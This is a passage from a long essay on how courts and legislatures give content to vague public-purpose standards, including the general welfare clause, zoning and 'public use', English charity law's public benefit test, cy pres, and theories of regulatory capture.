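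The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the programme even though farmers were free to refuse the money, and despite the scale of the farm crisis. It held that the existence of similar local problems in many places did not free Congress from the limits on its powers. Roberts left open whether aid to farmers served the general welfare, so the Court adopted Hamilton's test without applying it.

The two halves of the opinion are hard to reconcile. Governments usually spend money to get somebody to do something, so the freedom to spend on matters outside its listed powers is of little use to Congress if it cannot ask for anything in return. Justice Harlan Stone made a similar point in dissent, arguing that Congress was entitled to see that the country got its money's worth. The National Constitution Center suggests that the decision followed Madison's logic more closely than Hamilton's.

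### Old-age pensions

The U.S. Supreme Court retreated sixteen months later. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, the government taxed wages and planned to pay pensions to retired workers from the age of 65. A shareholder in a Boston electricity company sued to stop the company from paying its share of the tax. In *Helvering v. Davis* (1937), the Court upheld both the tax and the pensions.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo accepted that someone had to draw a line between general and particular welfare, but thought no formula could fix it in advance. He left the choice to Congress unless it was "clearly wrong, a display of arbitrary power, not an exercise of judgment". He added that the general welfare could change, because needs that were once local could come to concern the whole nation.

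Cardozo then explained why pensions served the general welfare. Roughly three in four people aged 65 or over probably depended on others for at least part of their support. Of 224 factories in a 1930 survey, 71 had a maximum hiring age, and in most of those it was below 46. States would struggle to respond alone. A state that taxed its businesses to pay for pensions risked putting them at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, and its pensions might attract poor people from states that had none.

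The argument about the states implies that a problem is general if the states cannot solve it separately, which comes close to a definition. It would cover pensions and exclude a new roof for one town's library. But Cardozo did not make this a requirement, and he gave no example of spending that would fail. His actual test was much weaker, because almost any programme has some argument behind it, and a few days of hearings would be evidence that Congress had exercised its judgment.

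In *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis*, decided on the same day, Cardozo upheld a federal tax that employers could largely offset by paying into a state unemployment scheme. The challenger argued that the tax forced states to create such schemes. Cardozo answered that temptation is not coercion, though he accepted that at some point "pressure turns into compulsion". The Court first found that a federal grant had reached that point 75 years later.

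### Highway money and the drinking age

In the 1980s South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer containing up to 3.2 per cent alcohol. In 1984 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to withhold some federal highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota sued, arguing mainly that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, left the regulation of alcohol to the states.

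In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law tying some federal highway funds to a drinking age of 21, without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly. Chief Justice William Rehnquist gathered the limits on federal grants from earlier cases. The first was that the spending must serve the general welfare, and he wrote that courts should "defer substantially" to Congress on this question. He noted in a footnote that the Court had recently questioned whether "general welfare" was "a judicially enforceable restriction at all".

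The other limits concern the terms of the offer rather than the value of its purpose.

| Limit | What it requires of Congress | How the Supreme Court has used it |
|---|---|---|
| General welfare | Spend for general public purposes | Has left the judgment almost wholly to Congress |
| Clear terms | State the conditions so that states know what they are accepting | Has ruled against the federal government in a few cases |
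| Relatedness | Connect each condition to the purpose of the grant | Never found a condition too remote |
| No unconstitutional conduct | Do not pay states to violate people's rights | Cited no grant that had failed this limit in 1987 |
| No compulsion | Leave states a real choice | Found one violation, in 2012 |

The requirement of clear terms treats a grant like a contract, which binds a state only if it knew what it was agreeing to. In 2006, for example, parents who had won a dispute with their school district under a federal law on educating disabled children wanted the district to pay their expert's fees. The Court ruled against them because Congress had not clearly told the states that accepting federal money could expose them to this cost. The rule gives state officials advance guidance that the phrase "general welfare" does not. But Congress can still attach almost any condition to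 a grant if it states the condition clearly enough.

Relatedness could have been a stricter limit. Rehnquist thought the link in South Dakota's case was obvious, because Congress paid for highways partly to make travel safe, and a presidential commission had found that young people drove to neighbouring states to drink. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, because the law stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive and did nothing about older drivers. One senator had told Congress that people over 21 accounted for 84 per cent of alcohol-related highway deaths. O'Connor warned that on the majority's reasoning, Congress could make a state move its capital because the location of government offices affects traffic.

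O'Connor wanted to allow only conditions that specify how the state must spend the money. Under her rule, Congress could require a state to build safer junctions with its highway grant but could not tell it who may buy beer. This would have been much easier to apply than asking whether a condition is related to the grant's purpose, since an official can describe that purpose broadly enough to cover almost anything. But the rule would also have prevented Congress from using highway money to discourage drunk driving, even though drunk drivers made the roads it was paying for dangerous.

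O'Connor readily accepted that a national drinking age would serve the general welfare, and even South Dakota did not seriously dispute it. The argument had moved to how Congress pursued that goal. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* (2006) reported that the Court had not struck down any federal statute under these limits since announcing them.

### When an offer becomes compulsion

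The limit on compulsion finally mattered in the litigation over the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, had covered particular groups of needy people, including children, pregnant women and the disabled. The Act required states to cover every adult under 65 with an income below 133 per cent of the federal poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people at first and at least 90 per cent later. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new funds.

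Seven of the nine justices found this threat unconstitutional in 2012. Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* reproduces the main parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, which relied heavily on the sums at stake. Medicaid made up over 20 per cent of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid between 50 and 83 per cent of that cost. Taking 20 per cent as the starting point, a state that refused to expand its programme could lose between

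0.20 × 0.50 = 10 per cent of its budget

and

0.20 × 0.83 = 16.6 per cent.

The money at stake in South Dakota's case was less than half of one per cent of the state's budget. At that rate, a state with a $10 billion budget would lose under $50 million, whereas losing Medicaid funds would cost it at least $1 billion. Roberts called the earlier penalty "relatively mild encouragement" and the threat to Medicaid "a gun to the head".

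The two cases leave a wide gap between these figures. If Congress had threatened to withhold all of South Dakota's money from the same highway programmes instead of 5 per cent of it, the state would have stood to lose twenty times as much, or up to 10 per cent of its budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* points out that Roberts set no standard for how much withheld money is coercive. A lawyer advising Congress could therefore be fairly confident that threatening half a per cent of a state's budget is not coercive, but would have to guess about 4 per cent.

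Roberts also compared the penalty with the state's whole budget, whereas Rehnquist in 1987 had described it as 5 per cent of certain highway funds. Roberts's measure makes more sense, because a state that loses 100 per cent of a tiny grant can easily do without it.

Roberts also reasoned that the expansion changed Medicaid from a programme for particular groups into part of a system of universal health care, and that states could not have foreseen this when they joined decades earlier. Critics reply that Congress could repeal Medicaid and then offer a new, larger programme on an all-or-nothing basis, leaving states with much the same choice. This is a good objection, but Congress would have to risk ending Medicaid altogether, which few legislators would want on their record.

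The Court barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that refused the expansion. Congress could still offer the new money on its own terms, and each state could decide whether to accept it. The ruling protected the states' freedom to refuse and did not depend on whether insuring more poor people would serve the general welfare.

### Conditions that Congress did not write

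The limits on grants became important again in 2025, when federal departments attached immigration conditions to money Congress had provided for other purposes. The Department of Transportation told states they had to cooperate with immigration enforcement to receive transport grants. The Department of Homeland Security put similar terms into grants for disasters and other emergencies. Groups of states challenged both policies in federal court in Rhode Island.

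In June 2025 Judge John McConnell blocked the transport condition, partly because immigration enforcement had too little to do with the purpose of the transport grants. In September Judge William Smith ruled against the Homeland Security conditions, finding them coercive, ambiguous and unrelated to most of the grants. Other courts need not follow these trial-court rulings, but both enforced the relatedness limit, which the Supreme Court had repeated for decades without ever finding a violation.

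This was probably easier because Congress had written the drinking-age law itself. Rehnquist deferred to Congress's judgment. A department that adds its own condition has a weaker claim to deference, because a judge can ask whether Congress authorised the condition, as judges had asked whether the FCC was acting within the Communications Act.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court also applied the comparison with contracts to the people a grant is supposed to help. Federal law requires state Medicaid programmes to let patients use any qualified provider. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions as well as other medical care, and the organisation and a patient sued. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, the Court held that patients could not sue to enforce the requirement because Congress had not clearly given them that right. Requiring clear terms therefore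 protects states from unexpected obligations, but it can also leave patients unable to enforce a condition written for their benefit.

### Zoning and the taking of homes

Courts have treated similar phrases in much the same way when states and cities use their own powers. In 1922 Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, adopted a zoning plan that kept industry out of some districts and apartment buildings out of others. Ambler Realty, which owned 68 acres there, said the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry, but that any part restricted to houses would be worth no more than $2,500.

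The Supreme Court upheld the plan in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926). Justice George Sutherland held that zoning was valid unless it was clearly arbitrary, with no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or the general welfare. If the case for a restriction was fairly debatable, the local legislature's judgment prevailed. Like Cardozo in the pension case, Sutherland reviewed the evidence before deferring, citing studies of fire, traffic and noise.

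Zoning could still fail this test. In 1928 the Court refused to let Cambridge, Massachusetts, restrict a strip of one owner's land to housing, because a court-appointed official had found that the restriction would not promote the general welfare of the city's residents. A judge can make such a finding far more easily about one strip of land than about a national pension scheme.

*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) concerned a different phrase, "public use". The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, wanted to clear part of a neighbourhood for offices, housing, a hotel and other development. It expected the project to create more than a thousand jobs and raise tax revenue. Susette Kelo and several neighbours refused to sell, and nobody claimed that their houses were in bad condition.

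The Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Court had long read "public use" to mean a public purpose, and he deferred to the city's judgment that its plan would serve one. O'Connor dissented, warning that the government could now take almost any home for the benefit of someone who would pay more tax on the land. The development fell through, and much of the cleared land stood empty for more than a decade.

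Stevens had noted that states were free to adopt stricter rules, and after a public outcry more than forty of them changed their laws. Florida largely prohibited taking property to hand it to another private owner, even to clear a slum. Many other states banned takings for economic development but kept an exception for "blighted" areas, often defined so loosely that an ordinary neighbourhood could qualify. The legal scholar Ilya Somin has argued that most of the new laws gave owners little real protection. Still, some legislatures turned "public use" into rules that a homeowner could understand, which the Supreme Court had declined to do.

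### Whether deference emptied the clause

Eastman objects that the Court has removed a limit the framers intended. He thinks Madison was right about the listed powers. He also argues, independently of Madison, that "general" must exclude spending for the benefit of a particular region or state. In his view, Congress should not be able to avoid this limit by giving every region its own project and calling the total general.

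His historical evidence is substantial. Between 1800 and 1860 nearly every president held a position close to Madison's, and several vetoed spending bills because of it. But Congress had been granting subsidies since George Washington's presidency and began funding roads and similar projects under Jefferson. Scholars listed in a Georgetown Law bibliography take several different positions on the clause. Robert Natelson, for example, reads it as forbidding Congress to favour narrow interests, while Lynn Baker argues that the framers had no single view of it.

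The textual argument is stronger, because even Hamilton said the purpose could not be purely local. A test that judges could use is hard to find. Brown proposes that spending should count as general only if it has substantial effects beyond its recipients. One of her examples is a bridge that would have linked Ketchikan, a town of 8,900 people in Alaska, to its airport. Congress set aside $223 million for the bridge in 2005, or about $25,000 per resident.

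The bridge is harder to classify as local spending than it first appears, because the airport served about 85,000 people a year. A lawyer for Alaska could argue that many of them came from other states, and a judge would have to decide how many visitors made the effects substantial. Brown's test would still improve on Cardozo's, because some projects would clearly fail it. Showing effects beyond the city would be much harder for a bike path to a baseball stadium, another of her examples.

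Any such test also needs someone who can bring a case. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that neither taxpayers nor states could challenge federal spending without showing a direct injury. Viewers in Mississippi later won the right to challenge a television licence as representatives of the public, but an ordinary taxpayer still usually cannot challenge spending on a wasteful bridge. A state that objects to the conditions on a grant may be able to sue, which is one reason most modern cases are about grant conditions.

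Defenders of deference reply that voters, not judges, should decide what the country needs. Cardozo wrote that his concern was "with power, not with wisdom". Justice Ginsburg (2012), in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, similarly wrote that the Affordable Care Act's requirement that people buy health insurance was Congress's choice to make, whatever anyone thought of it. She would also have upheld the Medicaid expansion, and she repeated Cardozo's argument that states acting alone would attract needy people from elsewhere. In its 1936 decision on farm payments, the Court had stopped a programme during an economic crisis because of a distinction between spending and regulation that it soon largely gave up.

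The reply is strongest for large national programmes. Tens of millions of people pay for Social Security or depend on it, so a politician who mismanages it can expect complaints. It is weaker for local projects. The $223 million for the Ketchikan bridge came to about 75 cents for each person in the United States, which gave few taxpayers a reason to object to a project that Ketchikan's residents had good reason to request. President James Buchanan described this problem in 1859, when he vetoed a bill to give federal land to the states for colleges. He warned that representatives would naturally prefer to get federal money for their own states, and that people spend lavishly what they obtain "easily and without responsibility".

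Publicity can overcome this. Opponents named the Alaskan project the "Bridge to Nowhere", and it became so notorious that the state spent the money on other projects and never built the bridge. The homeowners in New London received even more attention, and their defeat led to new laws across the country. But most local grants never become famous, and voters cannot punish anyone for funding a project they have not heard of.

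## How charity law gave "public benefit" content by analogy

In charity law, English judges worked out over about four centuries which purposes benefit the public, mainly by comparing each new purpose with those they had already accepted. Courts can leave the general welfare to Congress because voters choose its members, but a private donor decides what a charitable gift is for, so the judges could not defer in the same way.

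### A gift nobody could enforce

In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another. If a trustee gambles away an orphan's money, the orphan can sue. If the trust is for repairing a bridge, the people who cross the bridge cannot sue, because they have no personal claim to the money. English law therefore lets the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, sue on the public's behalf. But the judge must still be able to tell a proper use of the money from an improper one.

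In her will of 1801, Ann Cracherode left the Bishop of Durham the rest of her estate, about £30,000, to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choice. Her cousins claimed the money. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), heard in the High Court of Chancery, their barrister, Samuel Romilly, argued that "liberality" was far too loose a word. He said that people had once applied it to gladiator fights, and that in his own day it might cover a public exhibition of pictures.

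The cousins won, both at first and on appeal in 1805. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that a court must be able to correct a trustee who misspends the money, and to carry out the trust itself if he dies. It could do neither without knowing what the money was for. The bishop had disclaimed any personal interest in the estate, so his honesty was not at issue.

Cracherode's gift would probably have survived if she had written "charity" instead. A gift to charity did not fail for vagueness, because the court or the Crown could choose a suitable use for it. The bishop's lawyers cited an old case in which a court had spent a gift to the poor in general on forty boys at Christ's Hospital, a charitable school. In ordinary English, "charity" is hardly more precise than "benevolence", but judges had two hundred years of decisions on what counted as charity and no similar body of decisions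 on benevolence.

The distinction could be expensive. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords considered a will that left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects. The gift failed because the word "or" let the executors choose objects that were benevolent but not charitable. The executors had already paid more than £200,000 to 139 charities, and the dead man's relatives tried to recover it.

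### The list of 1601

Judges took their idea of charity from the Charitable Uses Act 1601, which Parliament passed to deal with trustees who stole or neglected charitable gifts. The preamble lists the kinds of gift Parliament had in mind, including relief for old and poor people, care for wounded soldiers and sailors, support for schools and university scholars, the ransom of captives and the marriages of poor maids. It also lists the repair of bridges, ports, churches, sea walls and highways. *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), an Upper Tribunal ruling on private schools, reprints the preamble.

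Judges treated the preamble as a set of examples because it does not define charity or mention public benefit, and it has large gaps. Its only religious item is the repair of churches, and it omits animals. Eldon described charitable purposes as those in the statute and those analogous to them.

The examples needed some order, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, supplied it in *Pemsel* (1891). The dispute was about whether a tax exemption for "charitable purposes" covered a trust that supported Protestant missions abroad. Under Scottish law, charity had to involve relieving poverty, but the Lords applied the wider English meaning throughout the United Kingdom. Lord Macnaghten sorted charity into four heads:

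1. the relief of poverty
2. the advancement of education
3. the advancement of religion
4. other purposes beneficial to the community.

The Upper Tribunal points out that the classification took up less than a page of an 18-page speech. Macnaghten had more or less taken it from Romilly, who offered a similar list in 1805 while arguing that Cracherode's gift fell outside it.

The fourth head alone would cover almost anything useful, but courts also required a purpose to fall within the spirit of the 1601 list. A lawyer therefore still had to find a similar purpose on the list or among those judges had added since.

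### From churches to crematoria

A judge reasoning by analogy starts with a purpose that the law already accepts, finds a relevant similarity between it and a new purpose, and accepts the new one too. Later judges can start from that decision. The law on burying the dead grew this way from a single item in the preamble.

| Year | Purpose already accepted | Likeness | Purpose admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
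| 1886 | Repairing churches | A churchyard belongs with its church | Maintaining a churchyard |
| 1905 | Maintaining a churchyard | Other religious groups bury their dead too | Maintaining Quaker burial grounds |
| 1935 | Maintaining religious burial grounds | The new cemetery extended a full churchyard | Maintaining a town's public cemetery |
| 1967 | Maintaining a public cemetery | Cremation also disposes of the dead decently | Providing crematoria |

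The last step came in *Scottish Burial Reform and Cremation Society v Glasgow Corporation* (1967). A non-profit society that promoted and provided cremation wanted relief from local property taxes, but the city of Glasgow denied that it was a charity. The House of Lords held that it was. Lord Reid explained that judges first looked for analogies with the preamble and later accepted analogies with any purpose already held to be charitable.

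Each step is small enough for a lawyer to predict, although few people in 1601 would have expected the repair of churches to lead to crematoria. The result depends on how judges describe what the old and new purposes have in common. The chain could continue to crematoria because judges came to see the purpose of a churchyard as the decent disposal of the dead. If they had accepted churchyards only as part of a place of worship, the chain would have ended before it reached a public cemetery. American judges faced a similar choice when they decided which neighbouring provisions would define the public interest in broadcasting.

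Reid also asked the lawyers for a case in which a purpose had benefited the public at large but failed because it fell outside the spirit of the 1601 Act, and they found none. Lord Upjohn agreed with the result but complained that judges had stretched the preamble "almost to breaking point". He thought nineteenth-century judges had often done this to save a dead person's gift from some technical rule. By 1967 organisations were using the same generous decisions to avoid taxes that everyone else had to pay.

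Some purposes still fail. In 2012 a housing association called Helena, which had to provide homes for the benefit of the community, argued that it was charitable. According to Maitland Chambers' *Helena Partnership Ltd v Revenue & Customs Commissioners & Attorney-General*, the Court of Appeal found no adequate analogy for housing people who had no particular charitable need, so the association owed corporation tax on its rents. In *Charity public schools yes public housing no*, the barristers Arden and Bates criticised the decision. Their comparison is awkward for the law because expensive private schools can be charities while a social housing landlord may not be. The reason is largely historical, since the preamble lists schools but nothing very close to ordinary housing.

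### Benefits for too few people

A useful purpose can also fail because of who it helps. The Upper Tribunal separates two requirements that older judgments tended to combine. The purpose itself must be beneficial, and the people who can benefit must be the public or a sufficient section of it.

*Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust* (1951) was decided on the second requirement. A trust paid for the education of the children of employees and former employees of British American Tobacco and its associated companies. The workforce exceeded 110,000, but the House of Lords ruled that the trust was private because everyone who could benefit was connected to the same employer. In an 1882 case, the Lords had accepted as charitable a trust that let certain inhabitants of Saltash, a small town in Cornwall, take oysters from the River Tamar. The number of people therefore matters less than what connects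 them. Without this rule, a company could give its staff a perk and have taxpayers subsidise it as charity.

This rule is one of the method's successes, because it is fairly easy to apply and a donor can learn of it before writing a will. Judges have long made an exception for trusts that relieve poverty, which may serve a group of relatives or employees. The House of Lords called this exception "anomalous" but kept it.

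### When a purpose also does harm

Analogy can show that a purpose resembles those of earlier charities, but the purpose may still do more harm than good. To decide whether it does, judges have to weigh the harm against the good directly, and they have usually avoided doing so.

In easy cases they did not need to. Lawyers often say that a school for pickpockets would not be charitable, even though it teaches. In 1923 a judge rejected a gift to train spiritualist mediums because the evidence that they could heal people was "nothing but vague expressions of opinions and belief".

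The hardest comparison came in 1947, when the National Anti-Vivisection Society claimed a tax exemption. Protecting animals was an accepted charitable purpose, and the society argued that ending experiments on them would improve public morals. The tax commissioners found that the experiments had led to many valuable cures, and that any moral gain from ending them would be much smaller than the medical loss. A majority in the House of Lords held that a court had to consider both the moral gain and the medical loss, and refused the society charitable status. Lord Porter dissented, saying he could not see how a judge was to weigh rival witnesses on, for example, whether a religion did good.

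The Upper Tribunal met this difficulty in the private-school case, where a group of education specialists argued that the schools harmed society by taking able pupils out of state schools and reducing social mobility. The tribunal accepted that it should weigh harms that opponents could clearly demonstrate. But it found that the group's evidence fell far short, and it doubted that a court could ever settle a dispute so dependent on political values. The schools kept the benefit of the established category. The tribunal's caution is understandable, but it favours long-established purposes over people who think those purposes have become harmful.

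### What a school owes those who cannot pay

Parliament wrote the judges' method into the Charities Act 2006, which lists twelve kinds of purpose. These include the first three from 1891 and newer ones such as human rights, amateur sport and environmental protection. A thirteenth category admits any purpose analogous to one on the list or to one already admitted by analogy. The Charities Act 2011 re-enacted these provisions almost unchanged. Neither Act defines "public benefit", which keeps the meaning judges gave it, but the 2006 Act forbade anyone to presume that a particular kind of purpose is beneficial.

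Many people expected this ban to threaten private schools. The Charity Commission, which registers and regulates charities in England and Wales, published guidance in 2008 telling charities not to restrict their benefits "unreasonably" by ability to pay. It then reviewed twelve charities, and Harvie's *Feeling the benefit* reports that two schools "failed". The Independent Schools Council, which represented about 980 charitable schools with average fees of £12,558 a year, challenged the guidance. The Attorney General also asked the tribunal how the law would apply to several imaginary schools.

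The earlier decisions on fees supported different conclusions. In 1967 judges accepted as charitable a non-profit private hospital in Sydney that charged at least £31 a week, partly because insurance let some people of modest means use it and partly because it relieved the public hospital next door. In 1983 an English judge accepted flats that elderly people had to buy. Neither case settled what a school had to do for a child whose parents could pay nothing.

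The Upper Tribunal held that a school is not a charity if its constitution admits only children whose families can pay. If the constitution is open to everyone but the school in practice takes only fee-payers, it remains a charity, but its trustees are failing in their duty. They must provide more than a token benefit for the poor, which here includes anyone who cannot reasonably afford the fees, not only the destitute. Beyond that, the trustees decide how much to do and in what form. A court will intervene only if they do less than any reasonable trustee would.

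The tribunal then tried this out on an imaginary day school with 70 new pupils a year and fees of £12,000.

| What the school provides | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| A full scholarship for 1 per cent of entrants, or one child a year | Not enough |
| Full scholarships for 10 per cent, or seven children a year | Probably enough |
| £1 million over five years for a state academy, and a senior teacher as a governor | Probably enough |
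| Free use of its football pitches, some science lessons and interview practice for state pupils | Probably not enough, even together |

Across eight year groups, scholarships for seven entrants a year would eventually cover 56 pupils, worth 56 × £12,000 = £672,000 a year. The payments to the academy would cost £200,000. The tribunal only had to decide whether a reasonable trustee could choose either option. It did not say the two were equally good, and it did not have to compare a few children's complete education with smaller improvements for many.

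A governor whose school offers three scholarships a year still cannot tell whether that is enough. The tribunal regretted that "there is no clear line", but gave a fair reason for not drawing one. A school with a large endowment can afford far more than one that relies on fees, so a single percentage would be too low for the first or too high for the second. The FCC's percentages gave television managers the certainty that school governors lack, but they measured only quantity.

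The tribunal found parts of the Commission's guidance wrong because they replaced the trustees' judgment with the Commission's own view of what was reasonable. Civil Society's *Independent Schools Council claims victory in public benefit case* (2011) reported the ruling as a win for trustees, while Holt (2011), in *Passing the test*, argued that it had broadly upheld the Commission's interpretation of the law. Both accounts have some basis, since the Commission was right that a charity cannot shut out the poor but lost the power to say how much provision for them was enough, a power that would have made the duty much easier to enforce.

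The tribunal suggested that the public argument was really about tax and that Parliament should resolve it. In 2025 private-school fees became subject to value added tax, and Parliament ended the schools' charitable relief from business rates in England, though the schools could remain charities. Parliament had chosen to subsidise this public benefit less than others, a ranking the judges had declined to make.

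### Changing a purpose that has failed

American courts eventually adopted much of this law, though the Supreme Court at first refused to enforce a vague charitable gift. In that 1819 case, a Virginian had left a gift to a Baptist association, and according to Justia's summary, its terms were too vague for the intended beneficiaries to claim it. The justices believed that the power to enforce such gifts came from the 1601 Act, which Virginia had repealed. The Court changed its position in 1844, in a case about a school for orphans in Philadelphia. According to the report of that decision, held by the Library of Congress, the Court had examined newly published English records showing that judges enforced charitable gifts before the 1601 Act existed.

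A charitable purpose can last for centuries, so the law needs some way to change it. The doctrine of cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as", lets a court do so in two steps. *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes these steps and applies the doctrine to OpenAI's plans. The court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The court considers a new purpose only if it has, and the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one, not simply one the board prefers.

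Massachusetts judges applied both steps in 1867. Francis Jackson had left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before the case ended. The court gave the $10,000 to the education of freed slaves in the South and the $2,000 to poor Black people in and around Boston. Cy pres here involves reasoning by analogy, as in the crematorium case, but it starts from one donor's purpose instead of all the purposes already accepted as charitable.

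Courts can apply the first step very strictly. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares were worth about $10 million, but a takeover made the fund worth more than $300 million by the mid-1980s. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the fund, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The state's attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 the judge refused it because spending the money in Marin was still practicable.

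The foundation was very likely right that the money would do more good elsewhere. But if that were reason enough to change a gift's purpose, anyone who could describe a better use could have the gift revised, and donors would have little reason to specify a purpose. Chan Loui and Horwitz call impracticability "ill-defined and rarely applied", so judges have some discretion, but the Buck case suggests that they will not use it merely to improve on a purpose that still works.

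### Who can go to court

In the United States, each state's attorney general enforces charitable purposes. The nonprofit-law specialist Chan Loui explains that the attorney general is a "necessary party" when a charity wants to change its purpose, so the board and a judge cannot settle the matter alone. Members of the public generally cannot sue, even though the charity exists to help them. Charity law has no real counterpart to the right that listeners won in 1966 to challenge television licences.

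Even a donor may have no right to sue. The Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut about $250,000 for scholarships, which went to nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in 1991, and the foundation alleged that the money had gone into general funds. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the foundation could not sue because it had kept no right to control the gift. The reasoning is that a donor who has given money away no longer has an interest in it. The rule also protects charities from donors who want to keep running them.

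Some states have made it easier for donors to enforce the terms of their gifts. In 2001 a New York court let Brinkley Smithers's widow, acting for his estate, sue a hospital to which he had promised $10 million for treating alcoholics. Many states have also adopted a uniform law that lets the creator of a charitable trust enforce it. These changes help because a donor is likely to notice a broken promise sooner than an attorney general's office, which has thousands of charities to watch and many other duties.

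Attorneys general also have interests of their own. In 2002 the trust that funds a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, considered selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The trust's money would have been safer spread across many investments, and one bidder offered $12.5 billion for the company. Residents feared losing jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trust gave up. Fisher argued that he had to consider the effect on the local public, but the trust's purpose was to support the school, and few of its pupils' families could vote in the town. The donor, Milton Hershey, had died in 1945, so he could not object on the school's behalf.

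## How regulated industries captured the standard, and how capture is shown

The FCC's commissioners, unlike Pennsylvania's attorney general, were not elected, but they faced steady pressure from the stations they licensed, because a single decision could end a station's business. Most listeners had little at stake in any decision and rarely heard about it. Critics have often concluded that broadcasters captured the FCC, meaning that broadcasters worked to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards their own, and succeeded.

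### How an industry steers its regulator

The most visible method is lobbying, and lobbyists can target Congress instead of the agency. Broadcasters defeated the plan for binding limits on advertising with help from the House of Representatives, which voted 317 to 43 in 1964 for a bill forbidding such limits. In his foreword to Krasnow and Longley's book, Newton Minow complained that people afterwards called the FCC a "spineless tool of the broadcasting lobby", although Congress had stopped the agency.

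An industry also has information that its regulator needs. An agency needs measurements to decide how far apart two transmitters must be, and stations and equipment makers employ many of the engineers who can supply them. Even honest engineers may study only the questions that matter to their employers.

Regulators' careers are another route to capture. In January 2011 the FCC voted four to one to approve the takeover of NBC Universal by Comcast, a cable company. Four months later Meredith Baker, a commissioner who had voted for the deal, announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) lists her move among several recent scandals that make capture plausible without proving it. The deal would have passed without her vote, and she may well have supported it on principle.

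Officials can also come to see an industry's problems as the industry sees them, even without pressure or the promise of a job. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". It is the hardest form of capture to detect, because the officials believe they are serving the public.

### Theories of capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney thought the Interstate Commerce Commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only making a prediction.

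In a 1952 article, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had come to rely on the railways it regulated. An agency needs political allies to keep its powers and budget, and the Commission had lost much of its early support from farmers and reformers. The railways praised it and defended it in Congress, and Huntington thought it had favoured them over trucks and barges in return.

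Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, generalized this kind of history into a life cycle of regulatory agencies in 1955. A long reform campaign produces a compromise statute, which is often vague. The young agency is energetic but inexperienced, and the industry fights it with better lawyers. When the public loses interest, the agency settles into managing the industry's affairs, and in old age it mainly protects existing firms.

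Broadcasting fits this pattern badly. In 1928, about eighteen months after Congress created it, the Federal Radio Commission made the decision that helped the networks most. Its successor adopted the rules against exclusive network contracts in 1941, when, on Bernstein's account, it should have been growing more timid.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. His account did not depend on regulators declining over time. An industry may want four things from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. It usually prefers barriers to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not admitted any new trunk airlines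 since its creation in 1938.

Industries can get such favours in a democracy because the stakes are unequal, as they were with the Alaskan bridge. Engstrom (2013) associates this point with the classic account of capture. Stigler added that a legislator who refuses ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and wins few votes in return.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways most on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short. He also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, he estimated

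limit = 12.28 + 0.0336F + 0.0287H + 0.2641R,

where the limit is in thousands of pounds, F is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, H is the average rail haul in miles, and R is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. A haul 100 miles longer therefore went with a limit 2,870 pounds higher. The three factors explained about half of the variation among states. For six-wheel trucks they explained about a quarter, and although Stigler called all three factors statistically significant, the effect of road quality was too uncertain there to rule out chance.

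The results fit his theory, but they do not exclude others. A legislature that cared only about its citizens would also keep heavy trucks off poor roads, and states with short rail hauls may have differed in other ways. The regression also contains no measure of what the railways did. Better evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations but allowed 14,000 if it served only one. This difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads, since the lower limit applied where the truck competed with a train.

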